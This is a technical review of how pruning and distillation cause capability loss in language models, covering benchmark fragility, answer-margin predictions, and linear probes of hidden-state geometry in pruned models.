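# Representation geometry as an explanation of capability loss in pruned and distilled language models

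## How models are pruned and distilled, and what a hidden state is

Pruning and distillation both produce smaller language models that are cheaper to run. Pruning removes parts of a trained model. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Developers often do one after the other, and the resulting model tends to keep some abilities almost intact while losing others badly. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing eight feedforward layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU only from 62% to 59%, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with written-out answers, from 48% to zero.

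Researchers have looked for the cause of such losses in hidden states, the vectors a model computes between its input and its output. The geometry of these vectors may explain a lost ability or only change alongside it, depending on how the models work and what each kind of compression does to them.

### One token's path through a transformer

Take the text "The keys to the cabinet". A good next word is "are", and a tempting wrong one is "is". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token in an embedding table, which gives a vector of fixed length: 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions, here without the rescaling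 that comes before each:

h_mid = h + attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h_new = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

A token's hidden state is its running vector after a given layer. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the vector. Only attention moves information between tokens, so some head has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model will predict the verb. The feedforward block works on one token at a time. Its first matrix produces a long list of neuron activations, and each neuron then adds a fixed direction to the hidden state, scaled by its activation.

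The output head follows the last layer and is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The score, or logit, for "are" is the dot product of the final hidden state with the row for "are". The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to its input and runs again.

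*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector as a communication channel, since layers have no other way of passing on results. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, and different layers can keep different information in different subspaces. The channel has no preferred axes, so rotating every hidden state, and the matrices to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything, and two models with identical behaviour can have hidden states that look unrelated when compared number by number.

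### What pruning removes

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights it removes. The traditional rule of deleting the smallest weights works badly on large language models. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why with a single output computed from two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, but x₁ is typically 100 and x₂ is typically 1. The traditional rule deletes w₁ because it is smaller, which reduces the output from 52 to 2. Deleting w₂ instead would reduce it only to 50. Inputs do differ this much in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, where a few coordinates of the hidden state are about 100 times larger than the rest.

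Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by its magnitude times the norm of its input:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over a calibration text, for which Wanda uses 128 sequences from a web corpus. In the example, the scores are 50 and 2, so Wanda removes w₂. It ranks the weights feeding each output separately and zeroes the lowest-scoring share of each group. It then moves to the next layer, whose inputs now come from the pruned layers before it. Wanda does not retrain the model. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-7B's mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%, compared with 46.9% under the traditional rule. LLaMA-2-70B lost almost no accuracy. SparseGPT, which also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate, performed about as well as Wanda. Both methods try to preserve each layer's output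 on the calibration text, without accounting for how that output is used.

Scattered zeros leave every matrix the same size, which limits the gain in speed unless the hardware can skip them. Some Nvidia chips can do so when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. Structured pruning removes whole units instead. *ReCal* (2026) explains that removing neuron j from a feedforward block in current models such as Qwen3 deletes row j from the two matrices that compute its activation and column j from the matrix that adds its result back. According to *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), removing an attention head deletes columns from the query, key and value matrices and rows from the attention output matrix. *Compressing LLMs with MoP* (2026) notes that such cuts usually narrow only the inside of a layer. The hidden state then keeps its length, so one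 can still compare it with the hidden state of the dense model, the original, unpruned model.

A whole layer can be removed because each layer adds its result to its input. If a layer computes h + f(h), deleting f leaves h, so the next layer still receives a vector of the right dimension, though one unlike those it received in training. To choose which layers to remove, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, tried deleting each in turn and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. They also tried a quicker score called Block Importance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors entering and leaving the layer. Layers that barely change the vector's direction count as dispensable. The score therefore relies on an untested geometric theory of ability loss. It also complicates later measurements,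 because removing layers with small angles makes it likely in advance that the pruned model's hidden states will resemble the dense model's.

Width reduction shortens the hidden state. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), from Nvidia, describes two 4-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One kept all 32 layers but had hidden states of 3,072 numbers instead of 4,096, and the other kept the full width but lost 16 layers. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral rotated the hidden states before shortening them. It used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors vary most, and kept only those. This is possible because of the freedom to rotate that Elhage and colleagues described. The risk is that an ability could depend on a direction with little variance, which would be among the first removed.

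Which pruned model measures better can also change with retraining. Muralidharan and colleagues cut a 15-billion-parameter model to about 8 billion parameters and measured how far its output probabilities were from the original's. Before retraining, the distance was 5.07 for a version with only neurons and heads removed, and 6.33 for one with hidden-state width reduced as well. After retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, the distances were 0.42 and 0.37, so the second version was closer to the original.

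### Two meanings of distillation

That retraining was itself distillation. The teacher and student process the same text, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities q towards the teacher's probabilities p. It does this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions agree. The student therefore learns from the teacher's whole distribution, including the relative probabilities of incorrect tokens.

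Distillation can also act on hidden states. Muralidharan and colleagues tested an extra loss term that penalises differences between the student's and the teacher's hidden states at chosen layers. Where the student's vectors had fewer dimensions, they trained a linear map alongside the student to convert them to the teacher's size. Nvidia's later models and Ministral 3 were trained without this term, by matching outputs only. Under output matching, any hidden states that give the same probabilities have the same loss, so a student's geometry can differ from its teacher's without the student having lost any capability.

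The survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) classes both approaches as open-box distillation because they need access to the teacher's scores or internals. Closed-box distillation uses only text that the teacher has generated. The "distilled" models that accompany *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) are existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples, which left their parameter counts unchanged. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses the term both for training on a stronger model's outputs and for making smaller, cheaper versions of a laboratory's own models. Only making a smaller version of a model is compression. A model fine-tuned on another model's outputs can also gain or lose abilities, but reduced capacity cannot explain the change because the model stays the same size.

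### Representation geometry

Running a few thousand sentences through a model and recording the hidden states from one layer produces a set of points in a space of several thousand dimensions. Representation geometry is the study of the distances between these points, the angles between vectors, the directions that correspond to some property, and how widely the points spread.

A direction is the easiest of these to connect with an ability. If the hidden states for singular and plural subjects lie on opposite sides of a plane, the direction perpendicular to the plane encodes grammatical number, and a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on hidden states) can find it. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well true and false statements separate in the hidden states of a pruned Llama model. They divided the variance between the two groups by the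 variance within each, so a high ratio means two tight, well-separated clusters.

Rotating the whole cloud of hidden states preserves its spread and every distance and angle within it. But rotation can completely change the angle between a pruned model's hidden state and the dense model's hidden state for the same token, as well as the score of a probe fitted on one model and applied to the other. Some apparent damage may therefore be a change of coordinates that the rest of the model has already compensated for, particularly after retraining.

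### Present, readable and used

Suppose a pruned model completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". The hidden state may no longer encode that the subject is plural. It may still encode this, but in a form that the model's later layers cannot recover, or in a form that they can recover but that does not affect the output. Information is *present* when some decoder can recover it from the hidden state, *readable* when the model's own later layers can, and *used* when it affects the output.

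He, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed that the first two can differ in *Learning to Read Out*, the source of the cabinet example. They took a hidden state from an early stage in the training of Pythia-1B, a small research model. The output head from that stage scored "is" above "are", but the finished model's output head scored "are" higher when applied to the same vector. Pruning could cause a similar mismatch, since it changes both the hidden states and the matrices that act on them.

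The gap also exists in fully trained, uncompressed models. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving although Mary is the nearer noun. When asked to choose which of the two leaves, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct was right 25% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Applying the model's output head to hidden states at the best layer gave 67%, and a linear probe gave 90%. There were only 24 such sentences, and the probe's figure is the best over all layers and several choices of input. That selection inflates the figure, though hardly by the 65 points separating it from the model's own answers. The output head is trained to fit only the last layer, so a poor score at an earlier layer may reflect a mismatch. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model used the grammar, because a model that always picks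 the nearer noun will be correct on "John told Mary to leave".

Comparing a probe with the model's answer can also exaggerate what goes missing on the way to the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe on the last hidden state that recovered the right answer 74% of the time, where chance was about 2%, on trials the model had got wrong. That sounds like information going to waste inside the model. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample: a model that always ranks option A first, while its score for option B tracks the truth exactly. A probe will be right on every one of the model's errors, yet the scores contain everything the hidden state does. In symbols,

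H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the right answer Z once one has seen the hidden state R, the candidate scores S, or only the top choice Ẑ. Comparing a probe with the top choice mixes both steps. Separating them takes a second decoder, fitted to the scores.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property being probed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe for parts of speech may really be detecting word frequency, which correlates with them. Later layers may also not use what the probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a direct test, which trains a probe for a property, removes the direction it found from the hidden states, and repeats both steps until little remains for a probe to find. The model then continues from the altered hidden states. If its output does not change, it was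 not using the property. Some experiments that altered hidden states in similar ways found that the model relied on what the probe had detected, while others found that it did not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

### What a geometric explanation has to do

As sparsity rises, a pruned model's hidden states drift away from the dense model's and its benchmark scores fall. Nearly any measure of the drift will therefore correlate with nearly any score, so a correlation between them is not enough to explain the capability loss.

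An explanation of capability loss based on representation geometry has to identify which ability fails. Mistral's cascade of pruning and distillation reduced a 24-billion-parameter model to 3 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* reports that scores fell from 79.3 to 59.2 on the trivia test TriviaQA and from 91.6 to 85.5 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, but rose from 55.8 to 60.1 on mathematics problems. One similarity score for the whole model cannot account for these different outcomes, so the measurement has to focus on the inputs or directions that a particular ability depends on.

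An explanation based on representation geometry also has to predict the sparsity or the number of removed layers at which an ability fails. The prediction should come from the hidden states before anyone runs the benchmark, and it should hold for models that weren't used to find the rule. A geometric measure that declines smoothly through the point of collapse is of very little use for predicting where the collapse will happen.

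A geometric explanation of capability loss must also hold up under intervention. If a distorted direction or a lost dimension caused the loss, repairing it in the pruned model should restore the ability, and imposing the same distortion on the dense model should destroy it. A random change of equal size should do neither. A successful repair is evidence for a geometric property only if it changes nothing else. Pasting the dense model's entire final hidden state into the pruned model, for example, would restore the answer whatever the cause, provided the output head was intact.

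## Which abilities compressed models lose first

Researchers disagree about which abilities compression damages most. Some report that compressed models keep their factual knowledge and lose multi-step reasoning, while others report that they lose factual knowledge first. The disagreement comes partly from how benchmarks score answers and partly from what they count as knowledge. Once these differences are accounted for, a simple alternative to any geometric explanation is that compression first damages the abilities that were least robust in the dense model.

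### Evidence that reasoning goes first

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: two pruning methods (Wanda and SparseGPT), three quantization methods (which store numbers with fewer bits), and two distillation methods. For each ability, they divided the compressed model's score by the dense model's. Wanda at 50% sparsity left Llama with 84% of its score on knowledge benchmarks, 73% on instruction following, 68% on multilingual and cultural questions, and 40% on reasoning. GPTQ, a quantization method, preserved almost all of the knowledge score and 81% of the reasoning score.

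However, the knowledge benchmarks are multiple choice, while most of the reasoning problems require a written answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options. Wanda lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is a drop from 36.4 points above chance to 15.6. The model therefore kept only 43% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with the two thirds that the raw scores suggest. The table gives scores corrected in the same way for other versions of Llama. GSM8K needs no correction because a guessed number is almost never right.

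| Compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score kept | MMLU kept above guessing | GSM8K score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 46% | 9% | 12% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Minitron-Width (distilled) | 94% | 91% | 67% |
| Minitron-Depth (distilled) | 99% | 99% | 39% |

Correcting for guessing narrows the gap between the two abilities at 50% sparsity and nearly removes it under 2:4 sparsity, where both are almost gone. Qwen pruned with Wanda to 50% sparsity kept 90% of its MMLU accuracy above guessing and 87% of its GSM8K score, but only 56% of its score on the harder problems of MATH-500. Guessing also distorts the average reasoning score, which includes the four-option science test GPQA-Diamond. Llama scored 33% on this test before pruning with Wanda and 23% afterwards,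 which counts as 70% retained even though the pruned model did no better than chance.

The distilled models provide stronger evidence. Nvidia made two smaller versions of Llama. The one with half the layers, Minitron-Depth, kept nearly all of Llama's MMLU accuracy but well under half of its GSM8K score. Correcting for guessing does not narrow that gap.

### Evidence that facts go first

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion. They pruned six models of up to 33 billion parameters and looked for the highest sparsity that kept accuracy within a relative 5% of the dense model's. For TriviaQA questions answered from memory, the limit was 30%. It rose to 50% when the prompt also contained a passage with the answer, and to 70% on a test in which the passage gave a made-up answer that the model had to repeat instead of the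 true one. At 60% sparsity, models could still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt.

Every question-answering test required the model to write an answer that matched exactly, so answer format cannot explain this result. The result contradicts UNICOMP less than it seems to, because the tasks differ. Recalling an answer is different from choosing it from four options, and copying an answer from a passage is far simpler than doing several steps of arithmetic. In UNICOMP, pruning Llama to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT also removed over a third of its above-chance MMLU accuracy, so its factual knowledge was not intact there either.

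In a third comparison, reasoning appears more robust than knowledge. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 35 versions of six models on ten benchmarks covering reasoning, knowledge, social understanding and role play. When SparseGPT set half the weights to zero and could choose them from anywhere, GSM8K kept a larger share of its score than C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, in four of the six models, and in all six after C-Eval scores were corrected for guessing. The difference may be partly due to language, because Ning and colleagues used mostly English instruction data to choose which weights to remove, and pruning in UNICOMP hurt multilingual performance more than English knowledge.

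Whether a score rises or falls after pruning can depend on the scoring rule. Ning and colleagues scored GSM8K with strict matching, which accepts only a number that follows a fixed marker, and with flexible matching, which searches the output more broadly. After pruning, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 76% to 70% under flexible matching but rose from 34% to 44% under strict matching. The strict score rose because the pruned model used the expected marker more often, not because its arithmetic improved.

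### A shared order of failure

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) varied the damage, the task and the answer format independently to separate their effects. They tested eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 16 short-answer tasks. They damaged the models in four random ways (adding noise to weights, zeroing weights, silencing neurons and removing layers) and with three compression methods (Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ). For each task, the model answered in four formats, which were choosing among candidates, writing the bare answer, putting it into a JSON template and writing it twice.

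They first rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the dense model as 1. They then fitted

c_m(d) ≈ exp(−n_m × h(d))

where c_m(d) is the rescaled score on measure m (one task in one format) under damage d. The strength h(d) is the same for every measure. The fragility n_m belongs to the measure and determines how quickly it fails. If the damage leaves 80% of an ability with fragility 1, it leaves 64% of an ability with fragility 2.

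Within a model, tasks had nearly the same order of fragility under different kinds of damage. Task rankings under pairs of random damages had a median correlation of 0.90, and rankings under compression correlated with those under random damage at 0.875. Rankings were also similar across models for Wanda and SparseGPT, with correlations above 0.92, but not for GPTQ, where the correlation was 0.095.

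Answer format had a large and fairly regular effect. Under compression, writing the bare answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it, the JSON version 2.1 times and the repeated answer 6.5 times. A model that keeps 80% of an ability when choosing the answer would keep, by these ratios, 73% when writing the bare answer, 63% with the JSON version and 23% with the repeated answer. Most of the extra loss in the JSON and repeated formats came from broken templates rather than wrong answers. The difference between choosing and writing a bare answer is less certain, because it held in only five of eight models when Wang and Bagci set the chance level to zero for every written answer.

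They also rechecked 13 published rankings of fragile abilities. In nine, the gap between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared abilities within one format. One ranking that survived came from Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing 20% of a model's layers lowered its GSM8K score from 50.0 to 10.6, while its MMLU score held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. So layer removal does harm multi-step arithmetic more than factual recall, and format explains only part of the differences other studies report.

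### Common and rare facts

The idea that compression harms unusual cases first predates today's language models. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues compared image classifiers before and after pruning and collected the images on which the two disagreed. Many were mislabelled, were of poor quality or showed several objects. In *As easy as PIE* (2025), Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues repeated the comparison on text with BERT, an early transformer, and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network. They trained 30 copies of each version and compared the majority answers. The disputed texts were longer and harder to read than average, and accuracy on them fell much further than overall accuracy. These texts came from both common and rare classes, so an example can be vulnerable to compression without belonging to a rare class.

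For language models, Wang and Bagci measured rarity by counting how often each answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text. They included only questions the dense model had answered correctly. Facts with more common answers survived longer, with median correlations of 0.42 for capital cities (counting how often country and capital appear together) and 0.38 for science questions. In a control task, where the answer was a code given in the prompt, the correlation was 0.08. The effect is modest, but it appeared under every kind of damage they tested.

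This helps to explain why factual knowledge looks robust in one study and fragile in another. Recalling the capitals of well-known countries was among the last abilities to fail in the first, while MMLU knowledge questions were more fragile than the average task in the second. *ACE-Compression* found a similar difference in Qwen2.5-14B, where unstructured pruning left 77% of above-chance accuracy on C-Eval but 63% on the Chinese part of RoleEval, which tests more specialised knowledge about people and fictional characters.

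*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found that compressed models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular entities than on questions about obscure ones, although they remained most accurate on the popular ones. The study applied 11 compression methods to three models and grouped questions from the dataset PopQA by the popularity of the entity in the question. Removing 5% of Llama's layers made it fail on 38% to 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly about popular and moderately popular entities, compared with 19% of those about obscure ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second dataset, Head-to-Tail.

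Wang and Bagci offer two explanations. The first is that the entity in the question and the answer differ in popularity. For example, an obscure person can have a very common occupation. In their data on capitals, the capital's frequency predicted survival when they held the country's frequency constant (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.70), but the country's frequency had no consistent effect when they held the capital's constant. The second explanation is that a model may get some questions about obscure entities right by giving a common default answer, which damaged models tend to favour.

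Both explanations are plausible, but Wang and Bagci did not test either on PopQA. They also object that Wu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to facts the dense model knew. That is true of the main retention measure, but the 19% and 38% to 40% figures are based on questions the dense model had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers could still have been lucky defaults. Regrouping PopQA by answer frequency would do much to settle the question.

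### Predicting the losses without geometry

Rarity is one reason a model might only weakly favor a correct answer. A more general measure of this weakness is the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong candidate. Wang and Bagci measured the margin in eight dense models, and tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in all of them. The margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. Accuracy before compression was a weaker predictor, so task difficulty alone does not explain which tasks fail first.

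The reasoning behind the margin is simple. Suppose that the correct answer leads by m and that damage changes the lead by a random amount with typical size σ. The answer survives as long as the change does not wipe out the lead, so its chance of survival depends only on m/σ. For this to agree with the exponential formula above, fragility must be a power of the margin:

n ∝ 1/m^β

If the strength of the damage grows with σ², then β is 2, and halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile. The median estimate of β was 1.95, but estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07 across models. Wang and Bagci did this analysis after seeing the data.

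They then predicted how accurate compressed models would be on 12 tasks, always using four other tasks to estimate the overall severity of the damage. For the simplest prediction, they assumed that every ability declines by the same fraction. For the others, they added information about which abilities are fragile.

| Information used to predict each ability's loss | Median error, in percentage points of accuracy |
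|---|---|
| None (uniform decline) | 20.0–21.3 |
| Accuracy before compression | 18.5–20.5 |
| Answer format | 17.1–17.5 |
| Answer margin and format | 13.3–14.2 |
| Fragility measured in other model families | 11.7–12.5 |
| Fragility measured in the same model under random damage | 11.0–11.8 |

The best predictions use no hidden states and have roughly half the error of assuming a uniform decline. Fragility measured in other model families predicts the losses almost as well as fragility measured in the model itself. The remaining error is large for anyone deciding whether to deploy a particular model, and it exceeds the 10-point target that Wang and Bagci set in advance. But two runs of the same random damage at the same strength also differed by 11.7 points, so there may be little more to predict, at least for random damage.

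### What the margin leaves unexplained

The rival account works best on tasks with short answers, and Wang and Bagci limit their claims to these. On four longer tasks (written-out mathematics, code, instruction following and function calling), only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model had roughly the same fragility rank under noise and Wanda. In three of the four models, GSM8K was more fragile under Wanda than under noise, and this is the kind of loss that makes pruned models look uneven.

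Which abilities a model loses first also depends on how the weights to remove are chosen. Von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama again with SparseGPT, but used mathematics and science problems instead of web text to decide which weights to keep. The pruned model's GSM8K accuracy was 55%, up from 36.9% with web text, and its knowledge scores did not fall much. Both runs started from the same dense model, and so from the same margins.

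The location of the damage may also matter. When Wang and Bagci removed a block of layers just before the last one, the order in which abilities failed agreed only moderately with the order under noise in two of the three models they could measure, and not at all in the third, Qwen2.5-7B. *The Cost of Compression* (2023) pruned or quantized attention layers and feedforward layers separately to study the effect on stored knowledge. Damage to specific circuits could produce differences by location, which a single strength h(d) cannot represent.

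Even among short answers, answer frequency and margin poorly predict which individual facts a model loses. How well a fact survived random damage correlated at 0.69 with its survival under Wanda, compared with 0.36 for answer frequency and about 0.1 for the margin on that question. The relationship remained strong with both held constant. Some facts are therefore more robust than others for reasons not visible in the dense model's outputs, and hidden states are an obvious place to look for those reasons.

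There is a direct way to connect the two accounts. For answers of one token, the margin between a correct answer a and a wrong answer b is

(w_a − w_b) · h

where h is the final hidden state as it enters the output head, and w_a and w_b are the output head's rows for the two tokens. If pruning changes h by Δh and leaves the output head alone, the margin changes by (w_a − w_b) · Δh. The rival account treats this change as random noise with the same typical size for every task. A geometric account could measure it, and might find that pruning moves hidden states much further in the directions that some abilities depend on than in others.

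To add anything, a measurement of representation geometry has to predict which tasks lose more when their margin, format and answer frequency are the same. It should also help where the shared order of losses breaks down, as with long answers, late layers and GPTQ. And it could replace the four tasks that Wang and Bagci needed to estimate the strength of the damage, so researchers could forecast a compressed model's scores without running benchmarks on it.

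## What linear probes find in pruned models

A linear probe is the most direct way to check whether pruning has removed the information behind an ability. If a probe can still tell singular from plural subjects in a pruned model's hidden states, that suggests the model's verb agreement errors have some other cause. The probe's score is hard to interpret, however, because it also depends on what the probe learns from its own training data, which kind of linear classifier the researchers choose, and whether they fit it before or after pruning.

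### Fitting a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's hidden states separate true statements from false ones. They run a few thousand labelled statements through the model and save the hidden state of the last token at one layer. They then fit a logistic regression to these vectors:

P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector w has one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to match the labels without changing the language model. The result is the probe's accuracy on hidden states that were not in its training data. Measuring this accuracy at every layer of the dense and pruned models shows where the property is easiest to decode and how that accuracy differs after pruning.

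A probe's accuracy on its training data means very little, because a linear classifier with 4,096 coordinates can almost always fit 4,097 points perfectly, even when the labels are random. Test accuracy can also mislead if the test sentences are too similar to the training sentences. If "The city of Bhopal is in India" is in the training set and a near-identical sentence is in the test set, the probe may succeed by recognising names. Testing the probe on a topic left out of training is stricter.

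### What the probe learns by itself

Held-out sentences still share words with the training sentences. A probe for parts of speech can learn that the vector for "dog" goes with the label "noun" without relying on any grammatical information the model has computed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe on the random labels. No language model encodes an arbitrary assignment like this, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined

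selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network was much better at memorising the random labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes are also more selective in modern language models.

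Controls can reverse a comparison between two sets of hidden states. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Pruning could also make words harder to identify. A probe for grammar would then lose accuracy even if the grammatical information were intact. Running the control task on both the dense and the pruned model would show whether this had happened.

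*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes the use of random labels as a control. It argues that the control task tests pure memorisation, unlike natural language, because it gives "love" only one label when the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe, so that memorisation automatically counts against the probe.

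The control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether pasting in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

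### True and false statements in a pruned Llama

Fu and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after pruning half of its weights with Wanda. The statements they used covered six topics: city locations, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and assorted scientific facts. Each topic also had a negated version, making 12 datasets. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

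The linear probes used hidden states from layer 12, counting from 0, because the ratio of between-class to within-class variance was highest there. The ratio peaked between layers 10 and 15 at every sparsity tested. It fell as sparsity rose, but the curves for 20% to 50% sparsity looked similar, and the sharp drop came at 65%.

A logistic regression probe averaged 90.1% accuracy over the 12 datasets on the dense model and 77.8% on the pruned one. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe kept about 69% of its accuracy above chance. Accuracy also fell in Llama 2 13B (from 94.2% to 87.2%) and Mistral 7B (from 92.9% to 84.6%). For statements about cities, Fu and colleagues report results at several sparsities, along with perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

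| Sparsity | Perplexity | Probe accuracy, cities | Probe accuracy, negated cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.28 | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 40% | 10.14 | 90.1% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 11.97 | 89.7% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 12.56 | 85.4% | 68.8% |
| 65% | 14.21 | 81.5% | 63.2% |

The probe lost another eight or nine points between 50% and 65% sparsity. But on negated statements it had already lost 26 points at 40%, well before the variance ratio dropped sharply. Both measurements use the same hidden states, but they show most of the damage happening at different sparsity levels.

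A probe can separate true statements from false ones even when the ratio is low, because Fu and colleagues calculated the ratio for each coordinate separately and then averaged, whereas a probe can combine coordinates. Suppose one coordinate equals n + y and another equals n − y, where y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is noise with a variance of 100. The ratio for each coordinate is only 1/100, but subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 2y, which separates the classes perfectly.

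The choice of probe matters a lot too. Fu and colleagues compared four.

| Probe | Dense | Wanda, 50% | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 12.2 |
| Difference between class means | 90.2% | 74.9% | 15.3 |
| Separate directions for truth and negation | 93.2% | 85.6% | 7.6 |
| Consistency search, which needs no labels | 82.2% | 55.2% | 27.0 |

The "loss of truthfulness information" ranges from 8 to 27 points, depending on the probe. On negated statements about cities, logistic regression dropped from 99.4% to 72.2% after pruning, but the probe that uses the difference between class means dropped only from 99.7% to 95.2%. Both probes are linear and used the same hidden states. The pruned model therefore still separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly, and logistic regression had learned a direction from the other topics that did not carry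 over. On the original, non-negated statements about cities, the ranking reversed, with logistic regression at 89.7% and the difference of means at 76.1%.

Perplexity worsened together with the probe scores, so the probes may be detecting only general damage. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) pruned older language models and found that in most cases probe scores fell as the models' pretraining loss rose. Part-of-speech probes lost the most accuracy on rare words, which resembles Wang and Bagci's finding that facts with rare answers are lost first. A falling probe score is therefore weak evidence that pruning has damaged one ability in particular.

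Fu and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss. Their first remedy pruned the layers with the highest variance ratio less and the other layers more, keeping the overall sparsity at 50%. Logistic regression scored 77.5% with this remedy, slightly below the 77.8% for uniform pruning, and the remedy also did worse than uniform pruning in the other two models. They attribute this to a mismatch with outliers, weights whose Wanda scores are far above their layer's average, because the remedy removed many more weights from the earliest layers than a scheme designed to protect outliers would.

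The structure of a transformer suggests a simpler reason. Only layers 0 to 12 contribute to the hidden state at layer 12. To spare the middle layers, the remedy damaged the early layers, which supply the probe's input. Many of the middle layers come after layer 12 and cannot affect the probe. True and false statements are easiest to separate at layer 12, but much of the computation that separates them may happen earlier.

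The revised remedy used outlier-based sparsities for the first ten layers and kept the separability-based ones for the rest, which raised accuracy to 80.8%. Using outlier-based sparsities in every layer gave 79.9%, a difference smaller than the reported standard deviations of about two points. With the most accurate of the four probes, the two schemes scored 87.9% and 87.8%. Protecting outliers clearly helped, but there's little sign that the variance ratio added anything.

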